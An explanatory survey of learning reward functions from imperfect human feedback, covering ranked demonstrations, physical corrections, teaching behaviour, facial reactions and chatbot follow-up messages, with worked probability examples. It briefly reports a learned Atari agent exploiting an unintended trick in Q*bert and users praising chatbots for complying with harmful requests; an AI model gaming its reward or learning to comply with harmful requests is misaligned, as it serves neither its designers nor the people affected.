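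### Learning from the order of imperfect demonstrations

A learner that knows which demonstrations are better than others doesn't need to know how close any of them is to optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that inverse reinforcement learning usually fails to outperform the demonstrator because it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. If the owner always drives slowly because the controls are awkward, a learner using that approach will conclude that slow driving is good. But if her faster runs are ranked above her slower ones, the learner can infer that speed is good and drive faster than she ever did.

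T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network, using the Bradley–Terry loss on each pair, so that total reward rises with rank. The ranking also rules out any reward function that assigns the same reward to everything. To get more training data, T-REX cuts the demonstrations into fragments and assumes that a fragment of a better demonstration is better than a fragment of a worse one. This assumption is sometimes false, but it lets a dozen demonstrations supply thousands of comparisons.

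Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they gave it 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. In the eighth game, Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0.

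A program can score highly even when its reward estimate is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored about 32,000, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but its estimate predicted the scores of unfamiliar runs poorly. The program had found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which didn't happen in any of the demonstrations.

People's rankings are less accurate than rankings by game score. Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare videos of the demonstrations and collected six answers for each pair. The majority answer agreed with the true ranking between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. T-REX also learned useful rewards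 by assuming that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. A robot could make the same assumption while watching its owner learn the controls.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to do the ranking. Their method, D-REX, first copies the demonstrator's behaviour, then runs the copy with increasing random noise and ranks the noisier runs lower. If the robot touches the rug more often as the noise increases, the reward estimate penalises touching the rug. Anything equally common at every noise level gets little or no weight. The method assumes only that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the copy perform worse. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

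D-REX works for careless mistakes but not for consistent ones. If the owner always drives over the same corner of the rug because she thinks it is the quickest way, adding noise will make the robot drive over it less often, so D-REX will treat driving over that corner as part of what makes the original demonstration good.

The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

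demonstrator's shortfall > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ ÷ (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how far the demonstrator's average total reward falls below the best possible. ε_Φ measures the difference between the features that the learned and optimal behaviours produce, ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the reward estimate for any state, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per state and ε_Φ close to 0, the demonstrator has to fall short by more than 0.2 for the guarantee to hold. A bad demonstrator leaves more room for improvement than an expert, who leaves almost none, so the guarantee is easier to meet with a bad demonstrator if the reward estimate stays equally accurate.

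Rankings help keep the estimate accurate, because making the best behaviour optimal doesn't settle how the other behaviours compare. A reward function that gives 1 to the owner's exact route and 0 to everything else explains her demonstration perfectly, but it scores clipping the fringe the same as flattening the whole rug. A robot that can't follow her route exactly would have no reason to choose the lesser harm unless the two failures were also ranked. Brown, Goo and Niekum calculate that about seven random comparisons are enough to eliminate 99% of the possible reward weights, since each comparison removes, on average, half of those left. Real demonstrations are less varied than a random sample, so they will usually require more comparisons.

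### Better than the robot's own behaviour

A demonstration also has a natural place in a ranking that includes the robot's own attempts. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, assume that a good demonstration is better than anything the learner does, and that a deliberately bad one is worse. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, gives each demonstration τ the probability

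P(τ) = exp(β · r(τ)) ÷ (exp(β · r(τ)) + Σ exp(β · r(τ′)))

where the sum runs over all the recorded runs τ′ that rank below τ. This is the choice formula from before with a much smaller choice set, so the learner can compute the sum from the runs it has on file. If the demonstrations themselves have a ranking, the lower ones join the sum for those above them. Each kind of feedback can have its own β.

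Using a mixture of good demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD had a higher average score than two other methods in all four simulated environments tested, with 16 runs of each. One was a standard approach that learns from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, and the other imitates demonstrations while learning from comparisons. On Half Cheetah, where a simulated animal has to run, LEOPARD scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best alternative. With demonstrations alone, it led in three environments, but the standard approach did better on Cliff Walking, with 849 to LEOPARD's 580. The averages for Cliff Walking leave out a few runs with extremely low scores.

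These results come from artificial feedback. Programs trained on the true reward produced the demonstrations, and that reward was also used to rank them perfectly. The other methods couldn't use that ranking, so part of LEOPARD's lead may come from having more information rather than from interpreting demonstrations better.

Replacing some of the good demonstrations with bad ones raised LEOPARD's score on Cliff Walking from 580 to 883, but lowered it on two running tasks, from 5,020 to 2,870 on Half Cheetah and from 3,000 to 754 on Ant. A likely reason is that the agent loses 100 points for a single step off the cliff, so an example of what to avoid is useful there. In the running tasks there are many ways to fail, so a few bad examples do little to show how to run well.

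Ranking demonstrations above the learner's behaviour is a weaker assumption than optimality, but it can also fail. LEOPARD applies it to the learner's future behaviour as well as its past. If the robot becomes better at crossing the room than its owner, the reward estimate will still rank her demonstrations above its best runs, and training will push it back towards her level. Ranking the learner's behaviour above bad demonstrations can fail too, early in training. On Cliff Walking, the learner's early runs could be as bad as the bad demonstrations, so the researchers stopped assuming the runs were better.

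### Corrections

Suppose the robot starts along route A, and the owner pushes it sideways onto route D, which crosses only the corner of the rug. Her correction ranks D above A, but it doesn't necessarily show that D is the best route, since she may have pushed the robot only as far as she could reach.

The push changes the robot's position at only one moment, so the grounding function has to extend it to a whole trajectory. Jeon and colleagues use the grounding from a 2017 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues, who proposed treating physical corrections as evidence about the reward:

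ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq

Here ξ_R is the trajectory the robot was following, and Δq is the change in its position, or in its joint angles if it has an arm. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads this change over the rest of the trajectory while keeping the start and end in place. The result is the trajectory closest to the original that passes through the new point.

Suppose the robot's plan has five positions, and the owner pushes it 60 centimetres to the left at the third. If closeness is measured by ordinary distance, only that position moves, and the robot swerves out and straight back. The usual choice of A penalises differences in how far neighbouring positions move. In its simplest form, it shifts the five positions by 0, 30, 60, 30 and 0 centimetres, producing a smooth detour that the reward function can score.

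The choice set determines how much the robot learns from the push. Jeon and colleagues describe Bajcsy and colleagues' approach as comparing the push with every other push the owner could have made. If she could have pushed the robot all the way round the rug, stopping at route D implies that a metre of rug is worth between 1 and 4 seconds to her, as a demonstration of D would. Jeon and colleagues also describe a weaker model, *improvement*, in which the choice set contains only the original trajectory and the improved one. This gives the lower bound of 1 second but no upper bound.

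The weaker model is safer when pushing is difficult. If a metre of rug is worth 10 seconds to the owner but the robot is heavy, the stronger model's range of 1 to 4 excludes the true value, while the weaker model's lower bound still allows it. The stronger model learns more from an owner who can put the robot exactly where she wants it. A designer could also keep the larger choice set and subtract a penalty for physical effort, so a small push no longer implies the owner was satisfied with the result.

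Interpreting a correction as an improvement also avoids treating a half-finished correction as ideal. Jain and colleagues (2015) had earlier treated the improved trajectory as a demonstration but took only one small step towards the reward function that best explained it. Jeon and colleagues suggest comparing the improved trajectory directly with the original instead. The update then doesn't need to be limited to a small step, because this comparison doesn't require the new trajectory to be the best one.

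### Teaching and doing

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues in which 60 people recruited online moved around a small grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three tile colours either was safe or took away 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points.

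The people who were teaching visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over the same safe tiles several times. These routes were longer than needed to reach the goal, so a method that estimates skill from efficiency could give the teachers a lower estimate. The routes were still useful as lessons. A teacher loses no points by looping over safe tiles but would lose 2 points for each step if the colour were dangerous, so the loop is strong evidence that the colour is safe.

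Milli and Dragan call a person who simply pursues the reward *literal* and one who chooses informative actions *pedagogic*. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching. The two robots can draw different conclusions from the same route. Suppose the route round the rug is no longer than the one across it. An owner who minds about the rug always goes round. A literal owner who doesn't mind takes each route half the time, but a pedagogic owner who doesn't mind always drives across, to show that it is allowed.

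When the owner goes round, a literal robot raises the probability that she minds from 0.5 to 0.67. A pedagogic robot raises it to 1, because a teacher who didn't mind would have gone across. If the owner is teaching, the literal robot's conclusion is right but too weak, and another demonstration will strengthen it. If she is literal and doesn't mind, she will still go round half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then be wrongly certain that she minds.

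Milli and Dragan prove that the second error is never the cheaper one on average. They assume that the person and the robot share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's estimate, and compare three pairs of combinations:

- A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because the purpose of teaching is to help that robot learn.
- A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.
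- It follows that a pedagogic person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

The proof holds for any task, but it requires the robot to have an accurate model of the kind of person it expects. Milli and Dragan therefore checked the result on the demonstrations from the 2016 experiment. The pedagogic robot identified the reward function significantly less often from literal people than the literal robot did from teachers. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with teachers, the people it should in theory have understood best, although the difference wasn't significant.

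Part of the reason was that not everyone told to teach did so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

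Milli and Dragan found that a blend of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' demonstrations much better, but a robot that used the blend was no better at identifying the reward. A model can predict behaviour better by capturing habits that are the same under every reward function, such as how fast the owner drives. Those habits don't affect the likelihood ratio between two reward functions, so capturing them doesn't help the robot tell the two functions apart. The model may even get that ratio wrong while predicting behaviour better overall.

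Milli and Dragan's results favour a literal robot unless the designer has good evidence that people are teaching and knows how they teach. They suggest that making robots easier to teach may be better than giving them more elaborate models of how people teach.

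## Signals given without the intention to teach

An owner who frowns at the robot, or straightens the fringe of the rug after the robot has passed, leaks information about her reward function, as Jeon and colleagues put it. The robot has to work out what she was doing before it can use that information.

### What the person was trying to do

Metz, Lindner and colleagues list facial expressions, gaze and error potentials (electrical responses in the brain when someone notices a mistake) as feedback without intention. They also include cleaning something again after the robot has finished. In other cases, it is less clear whether the person intends to teach.

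| What the person does | What she is trying to do | What the robot might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frowns | Usually nothing | She dislikes something |
| Looks at the rug as the robot nears it | See what happens | The rug matters to her, for better or worse |
| Produces an error potential | Nothing | She noticed what she took to be a mistake |
| Cleans the table again | Have a clean table | The robot's result wasn't good enough |
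| Switches the robot off | Stop it now | Stopping seemed better than letting it continue |
| Rephrases a question to a chatbot | Get a better answer | The first answer fell short, or the question was unclear |

In the last two rows, the person deliberately addresses the machine. When she rephrases her question, she means to instruct the machine about its next answer, but she also gives unintended feedback on the previous one.

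Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to manipulate it. If someone frowns deliberately to influence a robot, the frown is evaluative feedback rather than an unintended signal.

### From a frown to an update

To learn from a reaction such as a frown, a system first estimates what the reaction means, usually with a trained statistical model. It then adjusts the reward estimate by an amount that allows for errors in that interpretation.

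Suppose recordings show that the owner frowns 60% of the time when she dislikes what the robot is doing and 30% of the time when she likes it. The likelihood ratio is 2, so one frown doubles the odds that she dislikes the behaviour and raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67. If she doesn't frown, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57, which lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.36.

An owner's dislike of one of a robot's rug crossings doesn't identify the owner's reward function. Suppose an owner who cares about the rug (hypothesis 1) dislikes 90% of crossings, while one who cares only about speed (hypothesis 2) dislikes 10%. If either owner frowns after 60% of the crossings they dislike and 30% of the others, the probability of a frown is 0.57 under hypothesis 1 and 0.33 under hypothesis 2. A frown therefore raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.5 to 0.63. A robot that treated every frown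 as proof of dislike would raise it to 0.90.

Many translators output a probability instead of a likelihood, which can cause a different mistake. If the owner disliked half the behaviour in the training recordings, the translator will respond to a frown with a 0.67 probability that she dislikes what the robot did. But if she dislikes only 10% of what the robot does now, the odds that a frown means dislike are 2 to 9, a probability of 0.18. The learner has to remove the effect of the proportion in the training data before it applies its own prior.

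If the robot treats ten frowns as independent, they multiply the odds of dislike by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.999. This estimate is too high if the frowns share one cause, such as low sun in the owner's eyes. After the first frown, the other nine would then have occurred whether or not she disliked the behaviour, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of dislike stays at 0.67. In an intermediate case, each later frown might have a probability of 0.90 if she dislikes the behaviour and 0.85 if she likes it. The probability of dislike after ten frowns is then 0.77.

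A camera makes this error easy to commit. At 30 frames per second, it records a single two-second frown 60 times.

### Learning to interpret faces

Training a model to interpret people's reactions requires recordings of people whose wishes are already known, so Cui and colleagues used money to give participants a known goal. They recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, and gave each $12 in poker chips to lease a simulated taxi on an 8 × 8 grid. The taxi earned the participant $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. It switched at random between three plans, each pursuing a different kind of object, so it often headed for objects that lost money. The researchers told participants that they were recording reactions for research, but didn't ask them to teach or to react.

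Six of the researchers first tested whether the faces contained usable information. They watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guesses. The six averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57 and the worst −0.18, and only the best was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

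The automatic translator uses existing software to measure facial muscle movements and head position in each video frame. A neural network takes these measurements from a short stretch of video and outputs probabilities for the three possible rewards, +6, −1 and −5. The network doesn't receive the state of the game, so it can't simply learn that passengers are good, and in principle it can work on other tasks.

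There are six ways to assign three rewards to three kinds of object, and the learner keeps a probability for each assignment, starting at one in six. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and, from the viewer's face, the network estimates a probability of 0.5 that the reward was −5, 0.3 that it was −1 and 0.2 that it was +6. The learner multiplies each assignment's probability by the network's probability for the reward that the assignment gives to roadblocks, then rescales the results to sum to one. The two assignments with roadblocks at −5 rise to 0.25 each, the two with −1 fall to 0.15 each, and the two with +6 fall to 0.10 each. Repeating this for every collision and pickup treats the reactions as independent evidence, which is wrong when, for example, ten frowns have the same cause.

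The translator ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings that Cui and colleagues had kept out of training. They then tried it in an informal live trial with ten new people, while the taxi changed its behaviour in response. In nine sessions the taxi earned more than a random policy would have, and in seven the assignment with the highest final probability was one that leads to optimal behaviour. Because of the pandemic, the participants were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home, so they had less reason to care how the taxi did.

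The translator also transferred to a different task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm put objects in a recycling bin, which earned them $2 for each can and cost them $1 for anything else. For each of eight arm movements, Cui and colleagues averaged the translator's positive-or-negative output over the whole movement and all the viewers. The resulting ranking of the movements agreed with the true one at τ = 0.70, although the translator had never been trained on the arm task. However, it had been trained on the same people's faces, and the score pools many viewers over only eight movements. A household robot would usually have only one person's face to work from, and that face would be unfamiliar at first.

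The translator was better suited to distinguishing good events from bad ones than to judging how bad an event was. Viewers reacted similarly to losing $1 and losing $5. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, typically by about 1.5 seconds, but across all gestures, reactions could begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. People grimace when they see a crash coming, so a learner that always attributes a reaction to an earlier action will sometimes pick the wrong action. Cui and colleagues also trained a network to predict the advantage of each action, which COACH needs, but it never did better than always predicting the average.

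Smiles were common in the recordings, but they weren't strongly associated with gains or losses. They were more useful in an earlier study, *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), which used facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches. In a pilot with seven people, expressions of amusement and contentment had correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 with ratings of the sketches. The researchers then recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches and trained the program to draw sketches that would produce more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration. In a blind test with 79 people, viewers preferred the new sketches 2,843 times (62%) and the old ones 1,770 times.

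A smile can therefore be good evidence in one task and almost worthless in another. Even in the sketching study, people smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own faces on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so a translator fitted to the first ten minutes might score later boredom as a fall in quality.

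### Acts done for other purposes

An owner who walks around her rug for months before she buys a robot leaves evidence in the state of the room. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* treats the room as the last frame of a demonstration that nobody recorded. The likelihood adds up every past that could have led to it:

P(state | r) = sum of P(past | r) over all pasts that end in that state

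Suppose the robot finds the rug unmarked. It knows that a single crossing would have marked the rug and that the owner has walked through the room five times since laying it. The clean rug is then the same evidence as watching her choose route B five times. At β = 1, it raises the odds of hypothesis 1 to exp(5), or about 148 to 1. If she laid the rug this morning and hasn't crossed the room since, the likelihood ratio is 1. If a cleaner removes all marks every evening, the ratio is also close to 1. The robot needs to know how rooms change, and roughly what happened in this one, before it can learn anything from a clean rug.

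The researchers give their algorithm this knowledge, together with a hand-written list of features, and test it in small simulated rooms. In the first, a person called Alice has walked to a door without breaking a vase in the middle of the floor. The robot, told to reach another door but told nothing about vases, infers that broken vases are bad and goes around. In another room it finds apples in a basket, infers that Alice wants more there and starts picking them. A robot following a simpler rule that penalises every change to the room would never pick an apple. In a room with a moving toy train, it breaks the train immediately, because this keeps the train in the same place.

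The method can't learn about choices Alice never faced. When the vase is far from any sensible route to her door, the intact vase is no evidence that she cares about it, and the robot breaks it on the way to its own goal. The method also can't distinguish between preferences that would leave the same evidence. After Alice has used one of two batteries to power the train, the robot infers both that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries. The error did no harm here because the robot put the other battery in the train.

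A state that someone has arranged to their liking also tends to get a high inferred reward, which encourages the robot to leave everything alone. The researchers therefore add the inferred reward to the reward in the robot's instructions, with a multiplier λ that sets the balance between them. They tune λ by hand, so the experiments don't show how a robot could find the right weight for this kind of evidence.

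Stopping the robot is also an act with another purpose, but here the robot knows when it happened and what it interrupted. Jeon and colleagues model it as a choice between two options. If the owner does nothing, the robot completes its planned trajectory. If she switches it off, the trajectory runs up to that moment and the robot then stays where it is:

P(off | r) = exp(β · r(halting)) ÷ (exp(β · r(halting)) + exp(β · r(continuing)))

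Suppose she presses the button to stop the robot in the doorway as it sets off along route A. Suppose also that having the robot wait there is worth 0.5 to her under either hypothesis, while letting it continue is worth 0 under hypothesis 1, where the rug matters, and 1 under hypothesis 2, where only speed matters. At β = 3, she would press the button with probability 0.82 under hypothesis 1 and 0.18 under hypothesis 2, so one press raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.5 to 0.82.

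A stop is stronger evidence when it leaves her worse off. If she needs the mug urgently and a halted robot is worth −1, the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.95. But the stop then has a probability of only 4.7% under hypothesis 1 and 0.2% under hypothesis 2. When an event is this unlikely under both hypotheses, the better explanation may be one that isn't on the list, such as a cat asleep behind the door.

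Jeon and colleagues add that the owner could have pushed the robot or spoken to it instead, so her decision to switch it off is also a choice among kinds of feedback, which suggests that halting was more appropriate than a correction. The robot can learn more from the same act by taking this *meta-choice* into account, if she knew about the alternatives and had time to use them.

### What chatbot users do next

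Chatbots collect unintended feedback on a much larger scale. When a user asks a chatbot to label the axes of a plot it has just made, she wants a better plot, but she also reveals that the first one was incomplete. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. Feedback made up more than half of the messages at later turns. Nearly all of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out an error or asking for missing details.

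Recognising this feedback automatically was difficult. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the translator. When it had to pick out the messages in a whole conversation that contained feedback, it found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it picked contained no feedback. A learner that trusted it would train on those messages too.

In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. On inspection, many were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and the user praised the model for complying. Converting that praise into a positive value correctly records what the user wanted, but a company wouldn't want its model to learn from that praise.

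Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints are useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten answers per run. Using the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. For example, when Vicuna was trained on WildChat data, using the complaint raised its MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it had before fine-tuning. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes gives less weight to the stated ones.

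In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to use. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and made four flawed versions of each, with a different kind of error in each one. They then asked models to improve these 2,000 flawed answers with and without simulated feedback. They also had the models improve 1,000 answers from real conversations, using what the user had written as the feedback.

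| Share of answers in which the model fixed the problem | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Introduced errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

The first two rows are the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For real conversations, an AI judge decided whether the new answer did what the user had asked, a test that favours a model that has seen the request. The judge's verdicts on these conversations also agreed poorly with a human check. Cohen's kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the introduced errors (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

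Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute earlier disappointing results to AI judges that compare two answers without being given the complaint. They selected the introduced errors that the large model had fixed only with feedback, and had a judge compare the model's corrected and uncorrected answers. The judge chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time. Errors that a model can't find on its own are apparently also hard for a model to detect when grading. This could explain some of the drop on WildBench, which GPT-4 scored, but GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where complaints mostly helped.

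A more direct method skips both the labels and the reward estimate. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recompute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in its original answer. The training signal for token i is

Aᵢ = log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

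Suppose a user asks for yes or no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains. With the complaint added to the model's context, the probability of "Yes" might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, giving it a signal of +0.41, while the probability of continuing after it might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, giving −2.3. Training then makes "Yes" more likely and continuing after it less likely. The signal identifies the part of the answer at fault, which a single rating can't do. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities should hardly move. But because the model interprets the complaint itself, any misunderstanding goes directly into its training.

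Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 follow-up messages from 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares answers, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. On IFEval, in which a program rather than an AI judge checks whether answers follow instructions, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The model that gained most on AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B, fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts, mainly mathematics and coding.

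Conversations that stop are harder to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in their collection because the user never replied to the first answer. Some of those users had presumably got what they wanted, and others had given up. If the two groups can't be told apart, abandonment has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but dropping these conversations leaves only users who had a reason to write again.

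An edit is more informative because it supplies a version that the user preferred to the original, much like a push that moves the robot onto a better route. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues that learns from users' edits to a model's output, but they regard most such methods as limited to particular tasks. An edit may also reflect a change of plan rather than a fault in the draft, as when a person shortens an email because she has decided to telephone instead.

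With follow-up messages, it can also be unclear whose reward the learner is estimating. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The complaint is clear, but it doesn't mean everyone who asks for pasta wants a vegan dish. An AI filter judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to all users who asked the same question. The rest is better suited to a separate estimate for each person. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) takes this approach, combining follow-up messages with a user's long-term history, and reports clear improvements when measured user by user.

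### Volume, error and consent

The best argument for collecting these signals is that they take no extra effort from the person. An owner who would never fill in a rating screen still reacts with facial expressions, and millions of people correct chatbots every day for their own purposes. Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative than deliberate teaching over the same period, but see it as a useful addition where deliberate feedback is scarce.

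Volume reduces random error much more than shared error. If every pair of n reactions has a correlation of ρ in its errors, averaging them is worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent reactions. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand reactions are worth about ten, and a million are worth hardly more. A translator that mistakes nervous smiles for pleasure makes the same mistake each time, so a learner that gives each smile a small but fixed weight will still become certain of the wrong answer if it sees enough of them. It needs to limit the total weight of smiles as well as the weight of each one.

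It is also often unclear what a reaction refers to. A person may frown because they expect a crash, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assign every complaint to the latest answer when some may refer to an earlier one. Linking a reaction to the wrong event makes it less useful, even if the translator has correctly judged whether it is positive.

Using these signals also raises a problem of consent, which changing their weight cannot solve. Cui and colleagues warn that others could misuse their method to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without permission, infer those people's beliefs and make the messages more persuasive. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot, but a visitor who frowns in front of a household robot has not agreed to share that reaction.

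Asking for permission also changes the signal. The participants in the taxi study agreed to be filmed but weren't told beforehand how their reactions would be used. An owner who knows that her robot learns from her face may hide her irritation, or exaggerate a scowl so that the robot learns from it. A translator trained on people who didn't know their reactions were being used this way would misjudge both. The exaggerated scowl might deserve more weight than an ordinary frown, since she intends it to teach the robot.

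## Context variables

A frown is weaker evidence when the owner has a headache. Suppose that with a headache she frowns 80% of the time, whatever the robot does. The likelihood ratio of a frown is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the probability that she dislikes the behaviour should stay at 0.50. On an ordinary day, one frown raises it to 0.67. In ten crossings on a headache day, the robot will see about eight frowns. If it makes the ordinary update each time, it will raise the probability to 0.99.

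The headache could also change what she wants. The robot's motor is loud, so she may prefer it to drive slowly until she feels better. The context encoding C can record the headache, but a designer still has to decide how the learner should use that information.

### Two jobs for context

Context can enter the choice formula in two places:

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β(C) · r(ψ(c*), C)) ÷ Σ exp(β(C) · r(ψ(c), C))

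The context variable C changes which behaviour is good when it appears in r, and how reliably the person's choices follow her own reward function when it appears in β. For a signal that needs interpreting, such as a frown, a change in context that would otherwise change β may instead require a different translator.

Suppose a lodger shares the robot with the owner, who wants it to go round the rug. In three of his five choices between the two routes, the lodger chose driving over the rug. He may want speed, or he may want to protect the rug but tap carelessly.

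| | The robot learns a separate reward for him | The robot gives his choices a low β |
|---|---|---|
| He wants speed | It drives over the rug for him, as he wants | It keeps going round, so he never gets the fast route |
| He wants to protect the rug but taps carelessly | It drives over the rug, which nobody wants | It goes round, as both people want |

If he taps the right button only 60% of the time, he has a 32% chance of making at least three mistakes in five choices, so the result in the bottom left-hand cell is a realistic risk. With a separate reward, the robot also has to rely mainly on his own few choices, while a low β lets it keep using what it has learned from the owner.

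### Where context comes from

Feedback can depend on the person, the interface, the task, the learner's current policy and earlier feedback, according to Metz, Lindner and colleagues.

| Source | Example | How a system can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The owner is tired or has poor eyesight | Ask her, or time her answers |
| Interface | The app always shows the robot's latest crossing on the left | Log what was on the screen |
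| Task | "Make the room cosy" depends on who lives there, and "empty the dishwasher" mostly doesn't | Label the task in advance |
| Learner's policy | The robot used to flatten the rug and now only clips the fringe | Save its recent behaviour with each rating |
| Earlier feedback | She has just given two one-star ratings | Keep the order and times of the ratings |

Comparisons depend less on some of this context than ratings do, because each option serves as a reference point for the other. An owner who rates a single crossing has to judge it against something else, perhaps yesterday's crossing.

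Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe how a rater's reliability can change within a session. Later answers can get worse from fatigue or better from experience, so a system can't simply reduce β with every question. If the questions come in a fixed order, fatigue always affects the same items. Some raters *straightline*, choosing the same response regardless of the question. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the effect of fatigue or distraction on feedback for reward learning.

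Response times, mouse movements and eye tracking don't require extra answers from the rater, but they are hard to interpret. An owner who takes twenty seconds to choose between two crossings may be thinking carefully, which suggests a higher β; may find them equally good, which suggests a small difference in reward; or may be on the phone, which suggests a lower β.

Expertise questions give more direct evidence about β. Suppose a test contains pairs of options that differ in reward by 1. Someone who picks the better option 90% of the time has a β of log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2, and someone who picks it 60% of the time has a β of about 0.4. The second person would have to give between five and six independent answers to move the odds as far as one answer from the first.

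Such a test works only for questions with right answers. A programmer can check whether a piece of code runs, but a "wrong" answer about the best route past a rug might only show a different preference. The designers' own answers are also an unsafe standard. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which the researchers agreed with hired raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on a summarisation task. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time.

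A *distinguishability question* is about how easily the person could tell two options apart. The answer helps distinguish a low β from a small difference in reward. If the owner says two crossings looked the same, the robot should infer little from her choice between them. But she may mean that they were equally good or that she couldn't see the wheels on a small screen. Only the first is evidence that the rewards are close, so the app should ask about each possibility separately.

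### When nobody records the context

Suppose the owner has a headache on one day in five and the robot can't tell which days. It can still average over the two kinds of day. On ordinary days she frowns at 60% of what she dislikes and 30% of what she likes, and on headache days she frowns at 80% of both. Overall, she frowns at disliked behaviour with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and at liked behaviour with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. One frown then raises the probability of dislike from 0.50 to 0.62. This is too high on headache days and too low on the others, but it is the best estimate the robot can make from a single frown.

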